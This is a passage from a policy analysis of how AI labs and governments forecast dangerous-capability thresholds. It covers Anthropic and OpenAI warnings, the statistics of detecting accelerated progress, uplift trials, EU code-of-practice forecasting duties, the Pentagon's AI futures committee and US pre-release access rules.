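Anthropic and OpenAI warned the public before all three of their decisions. Even taken at face value, three cases are weak evidence that their warnings reliably come in time. A company that gave timely warnings only 37% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing so three times in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

The decisions were also linked to the warnings. Anthropic had decided to protect its next top model whatever the tests showed, so its warning that the model might need ASL-3 was unlikely to look wrong. Companies also choose what to publish, so outsiders might not find out if a company noticed a crossing late or privately expected one that never came.

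Precautionary decisions also hide false alarms. Suppose that applying unnecessary safeguards does a twentieth as much harm as lacking necessary ones. A company should then activate safeguards whenever the chance that a threshold has been crossed exceeds about 5%. When the chance is just above that, about 19 in 20 activations will be false alarms, even though every decision was sensible. An outsider who sees only the activation can't tell whether the company thought a crossing was 6% or 95% likely.

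After a company decides to treat a model as having crossed a threshold, it has little reason to go back and check whether the model really had. OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology, and it was still treating its recent models this way in February 2026. If a company never re-examines the first model, nobody learns whether its tests led it to make that decision too early.

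None of the companies' warnings gave a numerical probability. A reader could take Anthropic's "substantial probability" to mean 30% or 70%. If Opus 4 counts as needing ASL-3, the Brier score is 0.49 for a 30% forecast and 0.09 for a 70% forecast. Words like "likely" caused the same problem in intelligence reports.

Outsiders made a few numerical forecasts of these decisions. *AI and Biological Risk*, written after GPT-5's release in August 2025, quotes two from forecasting platforms: a 65% chance that OpenAI would report a model at High or above for these weapons by the end of the year, and a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system. By the time the paper was written, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High, and Opus 4 had been running under ASL-3 protections since May.

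The forecasters were apparently unsure whether a precaution would count. The 37% forecast scores 0.40 if a precaution counts and 0.14 if it does not. A company could remove most of this ambiguity by publishing its own probability that the model has crossed the threshold and what evidence would settle the question.

### Detecting a doubled rate of progress

For automated AI research, Anthropic looks at the trend across models as well as the abilities of a single one. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it crossed if there is a "dramatic acceleration" that meets three conditions:

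1. The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
2. That rate is also twice the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.
3. Automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

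The second condition helps the company avoid mistaking an ordinary good year for an acceleration, but it could also make the company miss a large effect of AI. Suppose research is getting harder, so that without AI, progress would slow from 12 points a year to 6 on some index of ability. If AI keeps it at 12, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be but no faster than before, so the company would not count the threshold as crossed.

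A true doubling is also hard to see in a handful of releases. Take an index that normally rises by 3 points per release, with a release every three months. Each model's score scatters around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, because some models turn out better than others and tests are noisy. If progress doubles, the slope becomes 6 points per release. The uncertainty in a slope fitted to n releases is:

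standard error = 3 / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

With three releases this is 2.1 points, which is most of the 3-point change that the company is looking for. The table shows its chance of detecting the doubling if it knows the old slope exactly and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm:

| Releases at the new pace | Months from first to last | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 17% |
| 3 | 6 | 41% |
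| 4 | 9 | 72% |
| 5 | 12 | 94% |

In Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow 27-fold over nine months at the doubled pace, compared with about 5-fold at the normal pace. The company would therefore not have a good chance of noticing the change until much of the extra progress had happened.

The lab could react sooner by checking how far new models are above the old trend line. If it knew when the speed-up had started, two releases would give it the same 72% chance. But a single unusually good model would also be above the line, and the definition concerns the rate of progress, not a one-off gain.

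Noise affects the baseline too. Suppose the company looks back at three separate stretches of three models each, and the true slope was always 3 points. The fastest of the three will appear to average about 4.8 points because of noise alone. Twice that is 9.6, so progress would have to more than triple to meet the second condition. Longer stretches would reduce this error but would include older models, which may be less informative about current research.

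The choice of index also matters. On the capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI's models gained 49 points in three months, which left only 24 to gain. Progress on that test therefore had to slow by at least half over the next three months, even if the models were improving faster than before.

Anthropic's definition includes a doubling that the company "expects", so Anthropic can make its determination without waiting for the slope to change, as it did in November 2026. This avoids months of delay, but the determination is only as reliable as the forecast it is based on.

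Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

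Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview on November 29 in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements can both be true, because AI could be responsible for a large share of progress while the overall rate stays the same, as in the example of research that gets harder. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either. If a lab releases models twice as often but each one improves half as much, its index rises at the same rate as before.

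They do differ on the cause, which is the third of Anthropic's conditions. The October report attributed the above-trend model to resources, and a month later Kavukcuoglu gave AI much of the credit for recent gains. A steady index can't settle that disagreement, so the company would need to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, for instance by having some teams work without it for a few weeks and comparing their output.

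### A threshold that a model might cross in one jump

Anthropic has a higher biology threshold for new kinds of weapon. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing chemical or biological weapons at least as deadly as COVID-19. In practice, this means a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon. With only the best AI of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

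In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

The earlier cases support that doubt. Anthropic and OpenAI could warn about the lower biology threshold because their models had been approaching it in small steps. Those warnings aren't evidence that labs could also warn about an ability that appears suddenly in a single model. Pre-release tests might still detect it, but by then the model exists, and the company may already be using it internally.

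Testing for this threshold is also harder than testing for the lower one. A company can recruit novices and count how many complete a harmless task, but it can't easily find testers who know what a leading weapons specialist would do. *AI and Biological Risk* notes that a single expert did the hands-on testing of Opus 4 for what was then the equivalent threshold.

The same post gave late 2026 as its median date for AI that helps experts develop novel biological weapons. The forecast was based partly on the length of software tasks that AI could complete, which the post described as a very weak proxy. Anthropic's judgment about Mythos 5.2 is weak evidence for or against this forecast, because a median date leaves an even chance that the capability arrives later.

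Forecasters can estimate how likely a sudden jump in capability is even when they can't see it coming. If each new model has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold without an earlier model having come close, there is a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one of the next six will. That may justify starting on a safeguard that takes months to build, even though every current test is negative.

### Predicting human trials from benchmark scores

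The most direct evidence about misuse comes from trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model. These trials take months to plan, run and analyse, and by then the company may have released another model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the trial results for new models from test scores that are easier to collect.

They measure the benefit, or uplift, as a ratio:

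U = score of people with the model / score of people without it

An uplift of 1 means that the model did not help, and an uplift of 2 means that it doubled people's scores. Researchers would take the models that have already been through human trials and fit an equation that relates uplift to benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Each β is how much the predicted uplift rises with the score on its benchmark. A biology version might combine graduate-level biology questions with an instruction-following test, while a cyber version might use programming and hacking tests. When a minor new version of a model came out, the company would put the new version's scores into the equation and run another human trial only as a spot check or if the predicted uplift passed a set level.

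This would suit a company that releases models every few weeks, but there is very little data to fit the equation to. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, and only five report uplift figures. Those five report nine figures in total, for tasks as different as researching biological threats and reconstructing a virus. Most of the studies that give a sample size had between 8 and 25 people per group.

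The figures are also noisy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift of 2.1 in one trial on drafting plans to acquire bioweapons and 1.5 in another. Opus 4 had an uplift of 2.5 in the second trial, which is either 19% or 67% higher, depending on which result for the older model is used.

For reconstructing a virus, there are three figures:

| Model | Release | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.32 |
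| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1.97 |

An equation with a constant and two benchmarks would fit three figures perfectly even if the benchmark scores were random. Extending the trend over time would not have worked either. Uplift rose by 0.50 in the first three months, which projects to about 2.8 by November, far above the actual result.

More trials would help with these problems, but others would remain. New models usually score above all the old ones, so the equation has to predict outside the range of scores it was fitted to. As benchmark scores approach 100%, they stop rising even if models become more useful to an attacker. Uplift can also have a ceiling. If people score 25% without the model and the maximum is 100%, uplift can't exceed 4, whatever the equation predicts. If they score zero without the model, any success with it makes the ratio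 infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a separate warning flag, because the model has enabled people to do something they couldn't do before.

Benchmarks can also miss the abilities that matter. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier OpenAI models on the virology questions, so an equation based on that test would have predicted no extra uplift. Yet outside biosecurity testers found that its skill at gathering and combining sources gave it some qualitatively new abilities that would be useful to a malicious actor. Benchmarks can also overstate a model's skill if it can browse the web and finds the answers online.

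Because the company plans to run trials mainly when the prediction is high, it will probably skip any trial that would show that the equation underestimates a model. The equation would then keep making the same mistake. To find such errors, the company would have to choose some spot checks at random, including models predicted to be harmless.

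## How governments and regulators collect and revise forecasts

A company usually knows about its next model months before any government does. The European Union therefore asks companies for forecasts, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the clearest forecasting duty of any rules described so far. The United States has relied more on early access to new models, and Congress has told the Pentagon to set up a committee on future AI.

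### What the EU asks companies to forecast

Measure 1.1 of the safety and security chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to sort risks into tiers, which work much like capability thresholds, and describe the safeguards needed at each tier. A company with one of the most capable models must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, must explain its assumptions, and may draw on forecasts pooled with other companies.

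Companies must reassess their safety frameworks, which contain these estimates, at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to believe a framework is no longer adequate.

Successive estimates are hard to compare because the target changes whenever a company reaches it. Suppose a company at tier 1 expects to reach tier 2 in mid-2027. It reaches tier 2 in January 2027, about five months early, and then estimates that it will reach tier 3 in late 2028. Someone who saw only the two estimated dates would think that progress had slowed, although it had been faster than forecast. A company could prevent this misreading by giving a date for every tier in each estimate.

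Companies also have to say who is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Companies must give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. None of the four specifically covers forecasting, so a company could assign them all without making anyone accountable for inaccurate forecasts. It could fix this within the existing rules by making the risk owner responsible for forecasts and having the assurance staff score them later.

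The duty to forecast covers few companies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. That chapter is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the EU's AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways, which need not include a forecast.

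Outsiders may never see the estimates, because companies give their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and are required to publish at most a summary.

### What a pooled forecast would hide

The AI Office chairs a taskforce of companies that have signed the code. On March 27, 2026, the taskforce discussed an idea for pooling forecasts by having companies submit anonymous estimates twice a year. Participants disagreed about whether to do this twice a year or only once, and some worried about what the forecasts would mean for compliance.

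The AI Office has apparently not announced a decision since. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises the July 17 meeting, whose topics included monitoring how people use models after release, and clauses that let a company take more risk because a competitor does. The summary does not list forecasts as a topic.

A pool lets companies contribute without having to defend a number in public. But the usual ways of combining forecasts would mislead a regulator. Suppose that four companies each see a 5% chance of crossing some tier within a year, and a fifth sees an 80% chance:

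| Summary of the five forecasts | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 5% |
| Average | 20% |
| Chance that at least one company crosses | 84% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.2, which treats the companies as independent. If their progress is linked, the figure may differ, but it can't be lower than the leading company's 80%. The regulator mainly needs this number because one dangerous model may be enough to cause harm. Whoever runs the pool could publish it without naming anyone.

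Companies also define their tiers differently. If one company's second tier is roughly another's third, a pooled forecast averages answers to different questions. The companies would first have to agree on a common event to forecast, such as a model that doubles novices' success rate in a standard trial. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is enforcing rules against definitions that are partly the companies' own and hard to compare. She proposes a public taxonomy that would show each company's choices, such as when it stops testing, without dictating them.

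Averages can also hide revisions. If one company raises its forecast from 10% to 40% while three others lower theirs from 20% to 10%, the average stays the same even though one company has become much more worried.

Full anonymity would also rule out giving more weight to companies with good track records, a practice that helped in the forecasting tournament. Each company could keep the same code number from round to round so that its record could be tracked. But with so few companies in the pool, the others would probably soon guess which number belonged to the leader.

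The earlier look-ahead formula gives a reason to pool forecasts every six months rather than every year. If assessment takes a month and building a safeguard takes six, a yearly pool has to cover the next 19 months (12 + 1 + 6), while a half-yearly one has to cover 13. At ninefold yearly growth, effective compute would rise 32-fold in 19 months and 11-fold in 13. The argument for a yearly pool is that companies have to review their frameworks only once a year, and a company without new analysis might just resubmit its old number. A compromise could be a full estimate every year and a brief update after six months, in which each company would have to say what had changed.

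### What a company risks by forecasting

When the taskforce discussed pooling in March, the AI Office could not yet enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Companies therefore have more reason to worry about compliance than they did in March.

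Suppose a company forecasts a 60% chance of crossing a tier by June and has no safeguard ready by then. The regulator can use that forecast to show that the company knew about the risk. If the company instead forecasts 5% and then crosses the tier, it may have to show that its estimate was reasonable. The company can avoid both problems by giving a range such as "between 2027 and 2033", but the regulator learns almost nothing from a range that wide.

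A simple model shows how scrutiny could distort the numbers. A company believes that the chance of a crossing is p and reports q. It wants a good Brier score, but each increase in q also brings more questions from the regulator, at a cost of k × q:

expected cost = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² + kq

This is lowest when q = p − k/2. Without scrutiny (k = 0), the company does best by reporting what it believes. If k is 0.2, it reports 30% when it believes 40%, and zero when it believes 10%. It subtracts the same number of percentage points from high and low probabilities, so the smallest probabilities are the first it reports as zero, and these matter a great deal when the possible harm is large.

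Incentives can also lead companies to overstate probabilities. If the regulator penalises only threshold crossings that a company failed to predict, companies will report high probabilities for everything. The AI Office could reduce both overstatement and understatement by promising not to treat an honest forecast as an admission. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which makes it riskier for a company to submit a forecast that differs from the one it uses for planning.

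According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version. But a company can withdraw its signature at any time, which limits how much the AI Office can demand. If the forecasting duty became stricter, the companies whose forecasts matter most might withdraw.

### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

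*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence, examine how adversaries might develop and use them, and write policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist. The Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer co-chair it, and most of the other members are under secretaries or the seconds-in-command of the military services.

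Because the committee's members are so senior, someone who controls a budget is likely to read the forecasts. But the committee also makes the same people responsible for both forecasting and policy, which the founders of US intelligence estimates tried to avoid.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. It must send Congress one report by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The provision expires at the end of 2027. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about eightfold in the 11 months between the report and the expiry date, yet the law requires no second report. The law also doesn't require the committee to give probabilities. If the committee makes a forecast for 2030, it may no longer exist when that forecast can be checked.

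As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have announced setting up the committee or convening it. It could easily have done both in private, but Congress will notice if the January report doesn't arrive.

Another Pentagon group, the working council that coordinates responsible use of AI across the department, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to a report by Congress's auditors summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Meanwhile, staff in four parts of the department had problems that the council could have helped with. Both *Pentagon Responsible AI* and Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) report that the office responsible for this work had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February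 2026. The working council has no charter, whereas the law sets a minimum number of meetings for the steering committee, although somebody must still do the analysis between them.

Senator Jim Banks suggests questions for the committee in a letter included in his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He asks how well the department can predict what Chinese models will be able to do before their release, and writes that DeepSeek caught much of the national security community by surprise in 2025. He also asks which signs, such as power use or chip shipments, would reveal secret AI development. Warning staffs use similar lists of indicators.

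The Pentagon could answer the first question by keeping a record of forecasts. Before each major Chinese release, analysts would write down an 80% range for the model's score on a few tests. After ten releases, about eight scores should fall inside their ranges. If five or fewer did, the ranges were almost certainly too narrow, because well-calibrated analysts would do that badly only about 3% of the time. The Pentagon could build this record within a year or two, long before anyone could score a forecast about artificial general intelligence.

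Governments could also assign this work to a more permanent office. A draft amendment from June 2026, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would have the Pentagon's chief AI officer lead preparations for artificial general intelligence as a standing duty. Unlike a temporary committee, such an office could still exist years later to explain why an old forecast was wrong.

### Reports that predict and reports that measure

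Other bodies revise their assessments when they publish a new edition. The *International AI Safety Report* appears about once a year and is written by more than 100 independent experts. Bengio and colleagues list the members of its advisory panel, who include nominees from China, the United Arab Emirates and Europe. Shorter "Key Updates" come out between editions. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* announced one in November 2025, a few months before the full edition in February 2026.

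The report mainly reviews existing evidence. It also includes scenarios in which progress could slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically by 2030, but it doesn't give their probabilities. Someone who gives a slowdown a 10% chance and someone who gives it 60% can both agree with that forecast. Nobody can score it, because no outcome would prove it wrong, and without probabilities readers can't tell from one edition to the next whether the experts have become more worried.

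A document that needs broad agreement is likely to end up vague, as US intelligence estimates sometimes did. To avoid this, each contributor could privately give a probability for every scenario, and the spread of answers could be published. The LEAP panel already collects forecasts from hundreds of experts every month, so this would not take much work.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, mainly measures what models can already do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, summarises two years of the institute's own tests. It found, for instance, that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. This describes past progress, so readers have to make their own forecasts. If the pace continued, task length would grow about threefold over the 13 months that the safety team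 in the earlier example has to look ahead. If the doubling time fell to four months, it would grow more than ninefold. The institute could state in a trends report which of these it considers more likely, then check that forecast in the next edition.

The European Commission also reviews existing technology. On November 16, 2026, its AI Office presented an overview of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's advisory forum, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Such overviews are useful for forecasting, and the office could turn them into forecasts by adding dated predictions.

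All these publications become outdated quickly. By December 2026, the latest full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was ten months old. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown about sevenfold in that time. A forecast for specific dates can remain useful for longer than a description of current models, because it at least covers the period after publication.

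### Thirty days before release

The US government uses a different trigger, a company's plan to release a model. In an order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access. A developer can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

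The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, not from the later public release, as news coverage often suggests. The government may therefore get more than 30 days' warning before the public gets access. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group on June 26, and the government cleared it for a broad launch by July 8. That release is only a rough guide because it came before the framework was complete, but a similar 12-day preview would extend the government's warning to about six weeks.

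Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer just three days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Citing one unnamed source, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) attributes the shorter period to David Sacks, an influential adviser outside the White House. Some officials had wanted the framework to be mandatory.

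What the government can do in that time depends on how long each task takes:

| Task | Time needed | Fits into 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated comparison with earlier models | Days | Yes |
| Thorough tests near a threshold | Days to a couple of weeks, sometimes longer | Usually |
| New cyber defence directives for civilian agencies | 30 days allowed in the order | Barely |
| Designing the access framework | 60 days allowed in the order | No |
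| Building a safeguard, in the running example | 6 months | No |

With 90 days, the government could have done everything in the table except build the safeguard. In 30 days, it can find out what a model can do, look for software flaws that the model exposes and start repairing the most urgent ones, but it can't build a screening system or hire a team. Preparations that take six months have to start five months before the government sees the model, and only a forecast can justify starting that early.

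The access scheme also has gaps as a trigger. It covers only cyber abilities, so a model could help bioweapon makers far more than earlier models did and still not qualify. Older voluntary agreements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also cover biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But neither arrangement gives warning of models whose developers don't take part, which will often include the Chinese models Senator Banks asked about.

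The European Commission has had even less notice. PPC Land reports that on June 1 the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to the Mythos model, which had launched in April. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading labs. Such teams could follow models during training, which would come close to a rolling schedule. They would also see the results that each lab uses for its own forecasts.

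### Judging a threshold that nobody can see

The US framework was reportedly complete in early August, but the administration has not published it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. On June 12, ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

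The article comes from a left-leaning advocacy group. Its author, Adam Conner, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that outsiders cannot tell whether it was. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

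Secrecy also makes forecasting harder. Nobody outside the government can check whether it recognised a dangerous model in time, and a question such as "Will the NSA designate a covered frontier model by March?" may never have a public answer. Companies can't plan for a threshold they don't know, so a developer that expects its next model to score 60% on a hacking test can't tell whether that score would mean a month's delay.

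The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret, because attackers could use published tasks and developers might train their models on them. But it could publish how many models it had assessed, how many qualified and how long each decision took. It could also write down forecasts of future scores now and release them with the results two years later.

A separate accord from September may give outsiders slightly more information about the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. An auditor could check whether a company made forecasts as promised, but only if the company had committed to making them.

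### Do governments act on forecasts?

The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that decision-makers have underused AGI forecasts, and recommends linking them to specific choices. Recent US decisions are consistent with that underuse. The June order followed Anthropic's April announcement of what Mythos could already do, and it contains no forecast of when models will reach any level of ability.

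The government may have lost several months by waiting. Officials completed the framework about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos. OpenAI had said publicly on December 10, 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cyberattacks. If officials had begun then and taken the same four months, the framework would have been ready at about the time of the Mythos announcement. This is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI gave no probability that officials could have used to decide whether starting early was worthwhile. They might also have found it harder to agree on a framework before anyone had seen such a model.

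Forecasts have had a looser influence on Congress. Section 1535 would make little sense unless lawmakers thought that much more advanced AI might arrive soon. LawAI says the committee is meant to prepare the department for advanced AI and artificial general intelligence. Senator Banks wrote that many experts predict AI may soon match or surpass people at various tasks, and that the department should prepare for both rapid and slow progress. He named no forecast, date or probability, so his letter could have stayed the same even if the experts' median date had moved by five years.

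Officials may of course use forecasts without citing them, especially in classified briefings. A better test than counting citations is whether a different number would have led to a different decision. Governments could make this visible by choosing in advance what to do at each probability. If a preparation costs C and would prevent harm worth L should the capability arrive, it pays once the chance of arrival exceeds C/L. The figures here are only illustrative:

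| Preparation | Cost | Harm prevented | Start when the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan and exercise | $1 million | $100 million | 1% |
| Government test facility | $10 million | $200 million | 5% |
| Screening of all synthetic DNA orders | $100 million | $500 million | 20% |

With this table, a rise from 18% to 22% starts the screening programme, but a larger rise from 8% to 14% changes nothing. A government can therefore decide how often to review a forecast based on how close it is to the next threshold. If the forecast typically moves by 3 points a month in either direction, then at 18% it has about a one in four chance of being above 20% a month later, so a monthly review is worthwhile. At 10%, the chance is below one in a thousand, and a quarterly review would be enough unless a new model suddenly changed expectations.

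Estimating the harm is the hardest part, and officials will disagree about it far more than about the cost. If they put the harm from unscreened DNA orders at $2 billion instead of $500 million, the threshold for starting screening falls from 20% to 5%. A forecast of 8% is then enough to start the programme, and refining the forecast further would only delay it.
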